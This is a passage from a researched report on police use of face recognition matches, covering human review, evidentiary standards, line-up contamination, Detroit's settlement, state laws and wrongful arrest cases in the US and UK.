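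Two face recognition programs are more likely to share errors than two independent checks. Both work from the same picture, with the same glare or hat, and their makers may have trained them on similar photographs. If the police have put the wrong man's picture on the watchlist, both programs may correctly match him to it and so flag the wrong person. An agency can measure some of this overlap. Suppose each program wrongly matches 100 out of 10,000 pairs of lookalikes. If their errors were independent, both would wrongly match only about one of the same pairs. If tests show that both wrongly match the same 50 pairs, adding the second program removes only half of the first one's errors.

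A language model that reads only the first system's description of a scene can barely check the alert, because it never sees the footage. If it does see the footage, it might recognise that the flagged object is a clarinet or a crisp packet. There is little direct evidence on this, and the nearest comparison comes from checking research. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, compared groups that assessed whether social science results could be reproduced. People with AI help did better than teams led by AI, but no better than people alone. The result is a weak guide to what current systems could do with alerts, because AI has been improving quickly and checking a paper differs from checking a picture.

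The safest use of a second system is to stop alerts rather than strengthen them. When the two systems disagree, the reviewer has a reason to look again, though this will also delay or lose some correct alerts. Agreement between two face recognition programs means only that two pictures look alike, and seeing it may make a reviewer harder to persuade that both programs are wrong.

### Ben Green's objection

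Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require. As a result, the policies give officials and the public a false sense of security, which helps agencies adopt faulty systems. They also let agencies and manufacturers blame someone else when a system does harm.

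In an experiment described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Green and Chen (2019) asked people to make pretrial decisions from case files, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make the decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them. Discussing decisions to ban Gmail accounts, Green also said that overseers "have many cases to review" and little time, according to Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

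The New Zealand supermarket trial illustrates his point about blame, since the inquiry attributed all nine wrong approaches to human error. His point about false security applies to the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Under the law, this oversight is also meant to build trust and encourage people to adopt AI, as In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* explains, but that trust is misplaced if the oversight doesn't work.

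Green would require an agency, before using an algorithm, to justify using it at all, show evidence that its reviewers can do their job, and submit both the justification and the evidence for public approval.

Those who defend human oversight accept much of this criticism. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* calls oversight a necessary safeguard but argues that the EU's version rests on doubtful assumptions about human judgement. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that bad oversight creates an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They propose judging oversight by how much harm it prevents and dividing it among several groups. One group checks individual outputs, another looks for patterns over days or weeks and can have the system changed, and a third enforces the law. A reviewer who rejects a false gun alert protects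 one student, but only someone looking at thousands of alerts can see that the software keeps mistaking the same objects for guns. Their proposal is close to Green's, but they are more hopeful about the person who checks each output.

The same evidence could support removing the human reviewer. In their radiology study, Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists can learn to combine their own information with the AI's properly, it is usually better to give a case to a radiologist or the AI alone than to a radiologist with AI help. But a scan is often the main evidence for a diagnosis, whereas a police reviewer can check evidence other than the image that produced the alert.

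Green's objection is weakest where a reviewer can easily check the alert, such as by comparing seven characters on a legible number plate. It is much stronger for strangers' faces, where a reviewer may look carefully, follow every instruction and still be wrong. A police force that says its officers check every face match should be able to publish how many false matches they accept in tests, because it can't answer the objection well without that figure.

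## How much independent evidence is needed before a stop, an arrest or a penalty?

American police need more evidence for an arrest than for a brief stop, and prosecutors need more still for a conviction. Under published rules on face matches, a match alone can't justify an arrest, but many of the rules don't specify what other evidence police need. Some officers have added a witness's choice of the same face from a set of photographs, which is often weak evidence that the match was right.

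### From suspicion to proof

An American officer needs reasonable suspicion to stop someone briefly. The Detroit police manual, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), defines this as specific facts and reasonable inferences from them that would convince "an ordinarily prudent person that criminality is at hand".

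An arrest or a warrant requires probable cause. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court described this as a "fair probability" on which reasonable people would act. For an arrest, the facts must point to both a crime and the person who committed it. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Civil penalties, which include many camera fines, usually require only proof that the breach was more likely than not.

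Courts have not turned reasonable suspicion or probable cause into percentages, but a short calculation shows why the evidence should rise with the harm. Let p be the chance that the police have the right person, H the harm of acting against an innocent one, and B the harm of letting the right one go. Acting carries an expected harm of (1 − p) × H, and not acting carries p × B. Acting is therefore better when:

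p > H ÷ (H + B)

If stopping an innocent person for two minutes is a quarter as bad as letting a wanted person walk away, officers should make the stop whenever the probability that the person is wanted is above 20 per cent. If arresting an innocent person is as bad as failing to arrest a guilty one, the probability of guilt should be above 50 per cent before an arrest. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which implies a threshold of about 91 per cent for punishment.

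These ratios are moral judgements, and people will disagree about them. The formula also assumes that the police must act now or never. A detective investigating a theft from last year can usually spend another day on it without losing the suspect, so the harm from waiting is much smaller than B. When a further check takes little effort and nothing is urgent, the police should make it even if they already have enough evidence to act.

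### Why a line-up may add little

A piece of evidence helps to prove guilt only if it is more likely to appear when the suspect is guilty than when the suspect is innocent. The ratio of those two chances shows how far it should move an investigator:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if guilty ÷ chance of the evidence if innocent)

Suppose detectives think their suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the odds of guilt are 1 to 1. They show a witness his photograph among those of five fillers, people known to be innocent, and the witness picks him. If witnesses pick the true culprit 60 per cent of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 10 per cent of the time, the odds of guilt rise to 6 to 1.

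If a face search produced the suspect, he is in the line-up because he looks like the culprit. A witness might pick such a lookalike 50 per cent of the time even if he is innocent. Being picked then raises the odds that he is the culprit only to 1.2 to 1, although the witness has made the same identification and may feel just as sure.

The table adds a phone record for comparison. All the percentages are invented. The last column starts from a 5 per cent chance of guilt, which may be more realistic for one face on a long candidate list.

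| Evidence | Chance if guilty | Chance if innocent | Odds multiplied by | Chance of guilt, starting at 50% | Chance of guilt, starting at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witness picks an ordinary suspect | 60% | 10% | 6 | 86% | 24% |
| Witness picks a lookalike found by a face search | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 55% | 6% |
| Suspect's phone was near the scene | 80% | 2% | 40 | 98% | 68% |

Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, tested how often people pick a lookalike from a photo line-up. The 104 students in the study examined photographs of a man until they could sort his pictures from other people's. After a short break, they looked at six photographs one at a time and said whether each showed him. Some line-ups included the man, while in others the researchers replaced him with the face that software ranked as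 most like his in a collection of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 police photographs.

| Person in the suspect's place | Students who picked him | Students who picked a filler | Students who picked nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right man | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% |
| Closest lookalike from 500 images | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| Closest lookalike from 5,000 images | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| Closest lookalike from about 24,000 images | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

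By these figures, a witness's choice multiplies the odds by about 6.7 when the lookalike comes from the smallest collection, but by only 2.7 when he comes from the largest. The invented figure of 50 per cent is therefore too pessimistic for a search of 24,000 images. But police often search millions of images, and a larger collection tends to contain closer lookalikes. We can't tell from the experiment how far the value of a line-up would fall at that size.

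Real witnesses may also have had only a glimpse of the culprit, while these students handled clear photographs for up to five minutes. All the photographs were of Black men, so the rates may differ for other groups.

*Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data* explains that good lineup fillers protect an innocent suspect by drawing mistaken choices away from him, and that this protection fails when he stands out. In Argueta and colleagues' experiment, the lookalike from the largest collection attracted 20.2 per cent of choices, while each filler attracted about 8.5 per cent on average. Police could use five equally close lookalikes as fillers, but witnesses would then find it harder to pick out a guilty suspect.

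A witness's confidence is not a reliable sign of a correct identification either. Students who picked someone from a line-up without the right man rated their confidence at 6.2 out of 10 on average when the lookalike came from the largest collection, 5.4 when he came from the middle one and 5.8 when he came from the smallest. Only the difference between the largest and middle collections was statistically significant. Students were more confident when the right man was there, averaging 7.5, but a detective with one witness has no averages to compare.

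### Evidence that does not depend on the face

Phone location is useful because an innocent lookalike has no particular reason to have been near the crime. If the thief paid for something by card before stealing a watch, the card account may also lead to a name without anyone comparing faces. A forearm tattoo visible in the footage is also independent evidence, since the software compared only faces.

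The same checks can clear a suspect. Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describe people arrested for crimes in states they had never visited. A timecard, a geotagged post or a missing tattoo could end such an inquiry in an afternoon.

Independent evidence can still be weak. Proof that a suspect was in Detroit on the day of a robbery there does not depend on the face match, but most Detroit residents were also in the city that day. Phone records show where a phone was but not who carried it, and a friend may lie about an alibi. An investigator should therefore ask whether the evidence is separate from the match and how many innocent people it would also fit.

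### What police policies require

Police organisations accept that a facial recognition match needs supporting evidence. Wessler (2024), in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*, reports that the International Association of Chiefs of Police (IACP) has called a match "a strong clue, and nothing more" and said officers must corroborate it with other facts. The IACP's *Guiding Principles for Law Enforcement's Use of Facial Recognition Technology* also limit results to generating leads. According to an article in Police Chief Magazine, a match should not be the only basis for any enforcement action, which would include a stop.

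Orlando's police policy, quoted by the conservative criminal justice group Right on Crime, also treats a match as a lead and not as probable cause. It requires officers to act on the agency's "own identity determination", not on the search alone. But an officer could comply by showing the matched photograph to a witness. Orlando police did this in the case of Beau Burgess, who was at work 70 miles away at the time of the crime.

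Detroit's September 2019 policy had the same weakness. It defined a match as an investigative lead and left any connection with the crime to be established by "further investigation", but it did not require that investigation to be independent of the match.

### Robert Williams and the Detroit settlement

In 2018 somebody stole from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Michigan State Police searched about 49 million photographs for the face in the surveillance video, according to Argueta and colleagues. The search produced 243 candidates, and an examiner chose the one ranked ninth, an out-of-date driving licence photograph of Robert Williams.

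Detroit detectives then put Williams in a line-up of six photographs. BridgeDetroit reports that the person who picked him had not been present at the theft and compared the pictures with the surveillance video. The software had searched for a face from the same video, so the line-up was close to a human repeating the software's search.

Police arrested Williams in January 2020, more than a year after the theft, so they had plenty of time to check where he had been when it happened. His lawyers wrote in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2024) that he had been driving home from work, outside Detroit, and that the detective never checked. James Craig, then the police chief, called the investigation "clearly sloppy".

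The 2019 policy took effect after the search but before officers arrested Williams. It was also in force in 2023, when Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff after a match and a line-up. Wessler reports that James White, the police chief at the time, accepted that going straight from a match to a line-up could "taint the photo lineup".

Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024 and paid him $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. The settlement bars police from making an arrest, or seeking an arrest warrant, on a match and a line-up without "additional independent reliable evidence". The new lead report also tells detectives to carry out further "independent" investigation, while the 2019 wording that Wessler quotes does not include the word "independent".

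The settlement changes each stage of an investigation:

| Stage | Detroit's rule |
|---|---|
| Before a face search | The case must involve a serious violent crime or first-degree home invasion, and police must reasonably suspect that the person pictured took part |
| After a possible match | A second examiner and a supervisor must also approve the lead |
| Before a photo line-up | A supervisor must confirm that reliable, independent evidence links the suspect to the crime |
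| During the line-up | The witness must have seen the culprit in person, the officer showing the photographs must not know who the suspect is, and no photograph may come from the face search |
| Before an arrest or warrant request | Two commanding officers must approve in writing |

Detectives must attach the lead report to any warrant request. The report discloses any editing of the probe image, the date of the matched photograph and the number of other photographs of the same person in the database. The number of photographs may help expose a false match. Argueta and colleagues suggest that if the database holds five pictures of a man and only one ranks highly, the person in the probe image may not be in the database.

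The manual's list of acceptable methods includes phone data, DNA, a timeline and "eyewitness testimony". Police should not assume that all eyewitness testimony is independent evidence. A witness who remembers the number plate of the getaway car adds new information, but a second witness who picks the same lookalike as the first may be repeating the first one's mistake.

A federal court can enforce the settlement until June 2028. Detroit also agreed to audit arrests and warrants that followed face searches between 2017 and August 2023, and to notify prosecutors of any that lacked independent evidence. BridgeDetroit reported in 2026 that the police had completed the audit but could not immediately provide a summary.

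Detroit police made 136 facial recognition searches in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. Only one of the nine produced a lead. The police told BridgeDetroit that the stricter rules had led to the fall. They also said their reports include searches the state police made for them, so the department doesn't seem to have moved the work elsewhere.

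The rules may have discouraged detectives from running some useful searches as well as careless ones. The police department has no figures on how many searches led to an arrest or a conviction, so nobody can tell how many cases it lost or mistakes it avoided. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) recorded no searches that broke policy from January to mid-September 2025, but that figure doesn't cover what detectives did with the results.

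### State laws on face matches

The Security Industry Association's *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) lists 13 states with laws specifically about face recognition, while BridgeDetroit counts at least 15 that restrict or regulate it. Laws in Washington, Maryland and Indiana show how much the requirements for using a match can differ.

| State | Rule on a match | What police must add | Does the added evidence have to be independent? |
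|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 2020 | It can't be the sole basis for probable cause | Other lawfully obtained information or evidence | The law doesn't require it |
| Maryland, 2024 | It can't be the sole basis for probable cause or positive identification | Further evidence that establishes either one | Yes, police must obtain it independently |
| Indiana, 2025 | It can't by itself justify a line-up | Other evidence that the suspect committed the crime | The law requires evidence "in addition to" the match |

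Under the Revised Code of Washington (2020), police may combine a match with other evidence to establish probable cause. A line-up built around the match could apparently count as the other evidence. A court might still find the combination too weak, but the statute doesn't require police to look for anything else.

The Maryland General Assembly's *Senate Bill 182* goes further by requiring "additional, independently obtained evidence", but police could argue that a line-up is independent because a human witness made the choice. The ACLU of Maryland asked the state police to rule this out in their policy, since a false match can bias whoever looks at the photographs next. The ACLU's reading fits the purpose of the law better, because the word "independently" would add very little if a line-up counted.

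The Indiana Code's *Use of facial recognition technology* (2025) applies at an earlier stage. Police who have used face recognition to identify a suspect can't hold a line-up until they have other evidence against that person. The law took effect on 1 July 2025, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Eyewitness identification procedures* (2025). It resembles an American Psychological Association guideline, quoted by Argueta and colleagues, which calls for evidence-based grounds for suspicion before police put anyone in a line-up.

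The consequences of breaking these rules also differ. In Maryland, according to the text published by Counsel Stack, prosecutors generally can't use a result that police obtained in breach of the law's limits, or evidence derived from it. In Indiana, another section of the Indiana Code lets a defendant use a breach of the line-up rules to support a claim that the witness was mistaken. Maryland's rule gives police a stronger reason to comply, because they could lose the whole case.

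Montana and Utah require a warrant before a facial recognition search, with some exceptions. The warrant protects privacy but does little to show whether a match is right. Tech Policy Press' *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance* points out that a picture of someone committing a crime is probable cause for the search, so a judge could properly approve a search that returns the wrong person.

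Florida considered a rule like Indiana's in its 2026 session. House Bill 875 and Senate Bill 1202 would have barred police from holding a line-up after a face match unless they had a basis for suspicion "independent of the use of facial recognition technology". According to Right on Crime, neither bill received a hearing. Janoski (2026) reports in *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software* that New Jersey lawmakers were still trying to learn how police used the technology before deciding on restrictions.

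The dispute over California's AB 1814 shows why the choice of rule matters. The bill would have barred police from using a facial recognition match as the sole basis for an arrest, search or warrant. A California Assembly analysis lists the state's police chiefs among the bill's supporters and ACLU California Action among its opponents. Biometric Update's *California bill on police use of facial recognition passes second reading* reports Williams as saying that Detroit police had already done what the bill would require, and that it had not helped him. The police had a line-up as well as a match, so the match was not their sole basis.

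### Could a machine be as good as a trained dog?

American law already lets some alerts establish probable cause. In 2006 a Florida officer, William Wheetley, stopped Clayton Harris's truck because its number plate had expired. His dog, Aldo, signalled that he smelled drugs at the door handle. Wheetley searched the truck and found none of the drugs Aldo had learned to detect, but found ingredients for making methamphetamine.

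Florida's Supreme Court held that an alert by Aldo, a police dog, could not justify a search without records of how often he had been wrong on duty. The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Florida v. Harris*. If a genuine organisation has certified a dog after controlled tests, a court can presume that the dog's alert provides probable cause for a search, unless other evidence casts doubt on it.

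The justices preferred controlled tests of drug dogs because testers know where the drugs are. On duty, an officer who finds nothing after a dog alerts can't tell whether the dog was wrong or smelled drugs that were no longer there. Similarly, an officer who finds nothing after a gunshot detector alerts can't tell whether the detector was wrong.

This reasoning applies to machines as well as animals. Nathan Freed Wessler of the ACLU argues that face recognition "expressly cannot provide probable cause", according to Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* (2025). That is accurate for many police policies and some state laws, but it is less certain as a claim about the Constitution, because the Court in *Harris* rejected fixed checklists and told judges to consider all the circumstances.

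The comparison with dogs works best for live face recognition. In the Croydon pilot, at most four of the 161 alerts logged from January to March 2026 identified the wrong person. If a listed person is wanted on a current arrest warrant, a judge has already considered the evidence of the crime, and the alert only has to show that this is the person named. An alert that is right more than 97 per cent of the time seems to meet a standard of fair probability. But the officer can ask for identification within a minute, so there is little reason to rely on the alert alone.

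A face search based on old footage is very different from Aldo's sniff. Aldo sniffed one truck, which Wheetley had already stopped and whose driver was shaking and breathing fast. The search that led to Williams went through 49 million faces and listed the 243 closest matches, from which an examiner chose the ninth. Even excellent test results for the software would not have shown whether the examiner chose correctly.

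Police learn within minutes if a truck they searched has no drugs, but they may not learn for months that a person they arrested is innocent, and that person may be in jail the whole time.

A face search would deserve the same trust as a certified dog only if an independent tester checked the whole process, including the examiner. The test should use blurred and badly lit pictures like those detectives submit, and a database as large as the real one. It should also include many pictures of people who are not in the database, to measure how often the process wrongly matches them to someone who is.

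The tester would then count how many of the leads were correct. To show with 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of leads are right, the process would have to produce about 60 correct leads in a row. It would have to meet this standard separately for poor pictures and for groups with higher error rates, since a good average could hide a bad result for Black women. Defendants would need access to the results, because *Harris* gives them the right to challenge both the testing and the particular alert. A defendant might show that an officer prompted the dog, or that an examiner edited the probe image.

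Even if the process passed, police would still need evidence that the person in the picture had committed a crime.

### A proposed minimum for each step

The table sets out how much evidence US police and other agencies should have before each step. It does not cover emergencies.

| Step | Proposed minimum | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Checking records or collecting footage | An alert that a reviewer has not rejected | Argument |
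| Talking to someone who is free to leave | The same | The law requires no suspicion, and the review rests on argument |
| Brief stop | A reviewed live alert from a well-tested system for someone wanted on a current warrant, or in other cases an alert and an independent fact | Reasonable suspicion is law, and the rest is argument |
| Photo line-up | Independent evidence that the suspect committed the crime | Indiana law requires other evidence, the settlement binds Detroit, and elsewhere it is mostly argument |
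| Arrest for a newly investigated crime | Independent evidence linking the person to the crime, and an attempt to check where they were | Probable cause is law everywhere, Maryland and Detroit also require independent evidence, and the location check is argument |
| Civil penalty | Evidence that proves the breach without relying on the alert, and a chance to reply first | The law generally requires notice and a chance to respond, and the rest is argument |
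| Conviction | Proof beyond reasonable doubt without counting the match | The standard of proof is law, Maryland keeps matches out of trials, and elsewhere leaving out the match is mostly argument |

The proposal for stops is less strict than New York's policy, which doesn't allow a stop on a match alone. A live alert can be accurate enough to justify a short stop if the officer lets the person go as soon as identification shows the alert was wrong. A candidate from a search of old footage is much less certain, and the police usually have time to look for more evidence.

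An arrest on an existing warrant requires a different check from an arrest for a newly investigated crime. The officer has to establish that this is the person named in the warrant. Fingerprints or a reliable identity document can do that without relying on the resemblance that triggered the alert, and a phone record from the day of the crime is unnecessary.

A camera fine may need only one recording, because a clear photograph of a car crossing a red light is direct evidence of the breach. A benefit cut based on data matching needs more evidence. The agency should obtain the payslip or employer's record behind the flagged income and let the claimant explain it before stopping any payment.

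A judge can apply these minimums only if the police disclose the match. Yu and Wessler report that police in Maryland concealed a face match when they applied for a warrant against Kimberlee Williams, who then spent six months in jail. A warrant request should list the evidence that came from the match, including any later line-up, separately from the evidence that didn't. If all the evidence came from the match, the judge should refuse the warrant.

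## Do agencies follow the rule in practice?

Inspectors in Britain and journalists in the United States have found that police acted on face matches with too little supporting evidence, sometimes against their own department's written policy. Neither group could establish how often this happens.

### Inspections in England and Wales

His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which inspects police forces in England and Wales, published its findings on retrospective face recognition on 11 November 2026. According to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a post by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, UK police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74 per cent of them (about 216,000) returned at least one possible match for an investigator to consider.

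Bot Mutiny reports that inspectors found some investigators who did not know that a result was only intelligence, and others who "didn't always carry out enough corroborative enquiries" before acting. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the result that they took "inappropriate investigative action". Training might help the investigators who had never learned the rule, but it would do less for those who knew it and still made too few enquiries.

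Users made some mistakes before the software returned anything, when they uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces. If the software searches for a bystander's face instead of the burglar's, it may return the bystander's correct name, and a careful comparison of the two faces will then confirm the match. Only evidence about the burglary itself could show that the police have the wrong person.

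In Scotland, about 2 per cent of searches produced a match or lead, far below the 74 per cent figure, probably because the two groups of inspectors counted different things. The Scottish figure covers results that the police recorded as positive matches or leads, while the 74 per cent figure may include any face that the software returned. If so, most possible matches do not produce a positive match or lead, and an investigator who treats one as an identification will usually be wrong.

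Officers also failed to log some searches, according to CaraComp. The total of 291,341 may therefore be too low, and a person who became a suspect through an unlogged search would have trouble finding out why.

Earlier, in 2025, the same inspectorate had urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective face recognition and to require officers to search the Police National Database before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. The two positions are compatible, since a force can run more searches and check the results properly. But a detective about to close a case has usually run out of other evidence, so a match at that point usually has nothing else to support it. The detective must then reopen enquiries to test it.

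Ben Russell, who leads on face recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, responded that the police were committed to using it responsibly and welcomed the inspectors' recognition of its "exciting possibilities". Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch called the findings alarming and said innocent people were now more likely to be arrested for crimes in towns they had never visited.

### The Information Commissioner's audits

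The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, audited five police forces and reported in August 2026 that their compliance was mixed. It made 107 recommendations and called for clear senior oversight of the staff who use the technology, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*.

Muncaster (2026) reports in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* that compliance was lower for retrospective searches than for live cameras. One likely reason is that live deployments happen in public, with a van, a named operator and often a published log, whereas a retrospective search is done at a desk and nobody outside the investigation needs to know about it.

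The ICO gave Leicestershire Police reasonable assurance in an audit, but told the force to document its use of the Police National Database in its face recognition policy, Biometric Update reports. In Scotland, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner found that the police had no specific policy on retrospective image searches. Where the written policy is missing, officers may still learn the rule from a colleague or a training course, but supervisors have no local document to hold them to.

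These were data protection audits, so they are better evidence about policies, training and records than about whether particular arrests were justified. They also suggest that the public's main worries differ from what goes wrong in practice. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) describes research in which 53 per cent of people named accuracy as a top factor in regulating police use of face recognition, while 35 per cent named proper training for officers. More accurate software would produce fewer false matches, but investigators could still fail to check those that remain.

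### The Washington Post's investigation

In the United States, evidence comes mostly from reporters and lawyers, because no national inspectorate examines police departments. In January 2025 The Washington Post published a review of records from 23 police departments that had kept detailed information about their face searches. Fifteen of the departments, in 12 states, had arrested people after a match without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases this broke the department's own policy. In one report, police described an uncorroborated result as a "100% match".

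Fifteen out of 23 departments is a high proportion, but it doesn't measure the share of arrests, because a department with one such arrest counts the same as a department with 50. The sample also left out departments that kept no detailed records or refused to release them, and those may well be worse.

The Post counted at least eight people whom police wrongly arrested after a face match. It concluded that basic police work, such as checking an alibi or comparing tattoos, would probably have cleared most of them before the arrest.

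### Four arrests

Thames Valley Police were investigating a burglary when a search with the national facial recognition software wrongly matched Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer in Southampton, to a suspect. Officers handcuffed him at the home he shares with his parents and held him for almost ten hours, releasing him at two in the morning. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that the burglary took place about 100 miles away, in a city he had never visited. Choudhury says the suspect looked ten years younger than him, and he is claiming damages from the force.

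If that is right, the easiest check was to compare the burglar's picture with Choudhury as he stood at the door. His address, 100 miles away, should also have prompted someone to ask what else placed him in that city, although the distance does not prove innocence.

The case is also consistent with laboratory tests, in which the national software, at a low threshold, made far more false matches for Asian people than for white people. This can't prove that bias caused the error, since the software sometimes falsely matches white people too.

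Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had used a false military identity card to withdraw money from banks. A face search led them to Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. According to WDAY News, a detective compared the bank footage with her driving licence and social media pictures, and decided that her features, build and hair matched. This check relied on the same resemblance that the face search had found. A warrant followed, and US marshals arrested her in July 2025.

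She spent nearly six months in jail, first in Tennessee and then in North Dakota. Her lawyer obtained bank records showing that she was in Tennessee, more than 1,000 miles away, when the frauds took place, and prosecutors dropped the case on Christmas Eve. Investigators could have sought those records before requesting the warrant. Fargo's police chief later acknowledged that the department had made errors.

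In November 2023 a man tried to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. A face search returned Robert Dillon, who lived about 300 miles away in Fort Myers, with a score of 93 per cent. Police then put his photograph in a line-up, which could add little evidence beyond the match. They arrested him in August 2024, and prosecutors later dropped the charge.

Dillon says he had never been to Jacksonville Beach. The police had nine months to look for evidence that he had been there, such as a phone record, a card payment or a sighting of his car.

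The Pinellas County sheriff runs a face search system that many Florida agencies share. The county has replied that the user was at fault. Only the investigators could have checked where Dillon was, but an agency that supplies matches to others and relies on them to catch errors has good reason to find out whether they do.

Yu and Wessler report that Maryland police hid a face match from the judge in the case of Kimberlee Williams, who went to jail for six months. Both work for the ACLU, which campaigns against police use of face recognition, so their account should be read as one side's version. Police could have told the judge in one sentence that the name came from a face search, and the judge could then have asked what other evidence there was.

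### Immigration officers and Mobile Fortify

US immigration officers have reportedly been instructed to treat a match from a phone app as a finding rather than a lead. They use the app, Mobile Fortify, to photograph a person in the street and search government photographs for a match. It can return a name, a nationality and any deportation order. In 2025 Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said to the news site 404 Media that officials had told the committee they regarded an apparent match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. According to Thompson, they also said an officer could ignore a birth certificate if the app indicated that its holder was not a citizen.

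This is Thompson's account of a briefing, not the text of an order, and officers in the street may behave differently. If the account is accurate, officers are allowed to ignore a birth certificate, which removes the only protection a wrongly matched citizen has. The certificate is evidence independent of the app. It could be forged or borrowed, which is a reason to check it, but an officer who ignores it has no way to discover that the app is wrong.

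The app makes mistakes. In January 2026, 404 Media reported testimony from an Oregon court case that an officer had scanned the same woman twice and received two different names, at least one of which must have been wrong. If the officer had stopped after the first scan, nothing would have indicated a problem.

The Department of Homeland Security has defended the app as lawful. Illinois and Chicago challenged its use in a lawsuit in January 2026. In Congress, Thompson introduced a bill to confine the app to ports of entry, where officers have traditionally checked everyone's identity and travellers usually have a passport with them. Senator Edward Markey and others proposed barring immigration officers from using face recognition altogether.

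### What the known cases can't show

The Federation of American Scientists' count of at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States is a minimum. Calculating an error rate would require knowing how many arrests followed face matches and how many of those were mistaken. If one in 10,000 of the 216,000 British searches with a possible match led to the arrest of an innocent person, that would be about 22 people a year. At one in 1,000, it would be about 216, and either number is compatible with a handful of newspaper stories.

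An error becomes public only if the person affected learns about the search, proves their innocence and finds an interested lawyer or reporter. An innocent person who pleads guilty to a minor theft to get out of jail will not appear in the count of known errors.

Distance probably affects which cases become known. Choudhury, Lipps and Dillon all lived far from the crime, which made their innocence easier to show. A lookalike who lives nearby and was home alone at the time may never be able to clear their name. Searches of large databases also tend to return lookalikes from distant places, which may partly explain why the known cases involve people who lived far away, but local suspects can be misidentified too.

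Most of the people arrested in the known American cases are not white, although Lipps is white. This pattern may reflect the software's higher error rates for some groups, differences in whom the police search for, or differences in whose photographs they hold. The Federation of American Scientists expects errors to affect more groups as police use of the software grows.

The benefits are hard to count too. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says face recognition helps the police catch thousands of dangerous criminals every year. Some of them would have gone free without it, and a fair judgement has to include the victims they would have harmed. The police might have caught others through a fingerprint or a tip. But judging the rule means comparing face recognition with and without checks on its matches, rather than comparing its use with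 a ban. If Fargo's police had checked Lipps's bank records, they could still have used the software, and they would have gone back to looking for the woman in the footage.

### Why officers act on a match alone

Ignorance of the rule is the explanation with the most direct support in Britain, where inspectors described investigators who did not know it. It fits the American evidence less well, because most of the arrests that The Washington Post criticised broke policies that the departments had already written. Some officers may never have read those policies, though.

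Urgency explains little, since Dillon was arrested nine months after the incident and Robert Williams, in Detroit, more than a year after the theft. A heavy caseload is a more plausible explanation. A detective with 40 open cases may accept a match because it lets them close one, even if nobody is in danger. None of the inspections or investigations measured the effect of caseload, so this explanation remains a guess.

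Police forces also have reasons to want more names, as British forces showed when they lobbied for a biased search setting. A force that values the number of leads may put little effort into discarding them.

Agencies have rarely faced serious consequences for breaking the rule. By contrast, US regulators barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops for five years after staff confronted customers over false matches and searched an 11-year-old girl. A police department that arrests the wrong person may pay damages, usually years later, but can generally keep running face recognition searches. Detroit is an exception because a court enforces its settlement. Its searches fell sharply under the new rules, which suggests that police respond to a rule when breaking it has consequences, though the fall doesn't show whether they checked the remaining matches better.

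Secrecy makes the other problems harder to correct. In an earlier investigation published in October 2024, The Washington Post found that officers often left the software out of their reports, for example by writing that they had identified a suspect "through investigative means". A defence lawyer who doesn't know about a search can't ask how many other faces it returned, and a judge can't penalise a breach that nobody has disclosed. Training, lighter caseloads and penalties would take time and money. Recording every search and telling the defendant about it would take much less of both, and would show whether the other remedies were working.

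## Which laws forbid acting on an automated result alone?

European and British laws limit action on an automated result in two ways. Some rules require a person to take part in the decision, while others require evidence besides the machine's output. If an officer carefully compares a face match with the footage, decides it is right and makes an arrest without looking for anything else, a person has taken part in the decision, but the match is still the only evidence. Both kinds of rule use the word "solely", so a reader has to check what it refers to in each.

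### Decisions without a person

In *Explaining automated decision-making*, Rijo (2026) traces the requirement for human involvement to a 1978 French law that barred courts from relying solely on automated processing to assess someone's behaviour.

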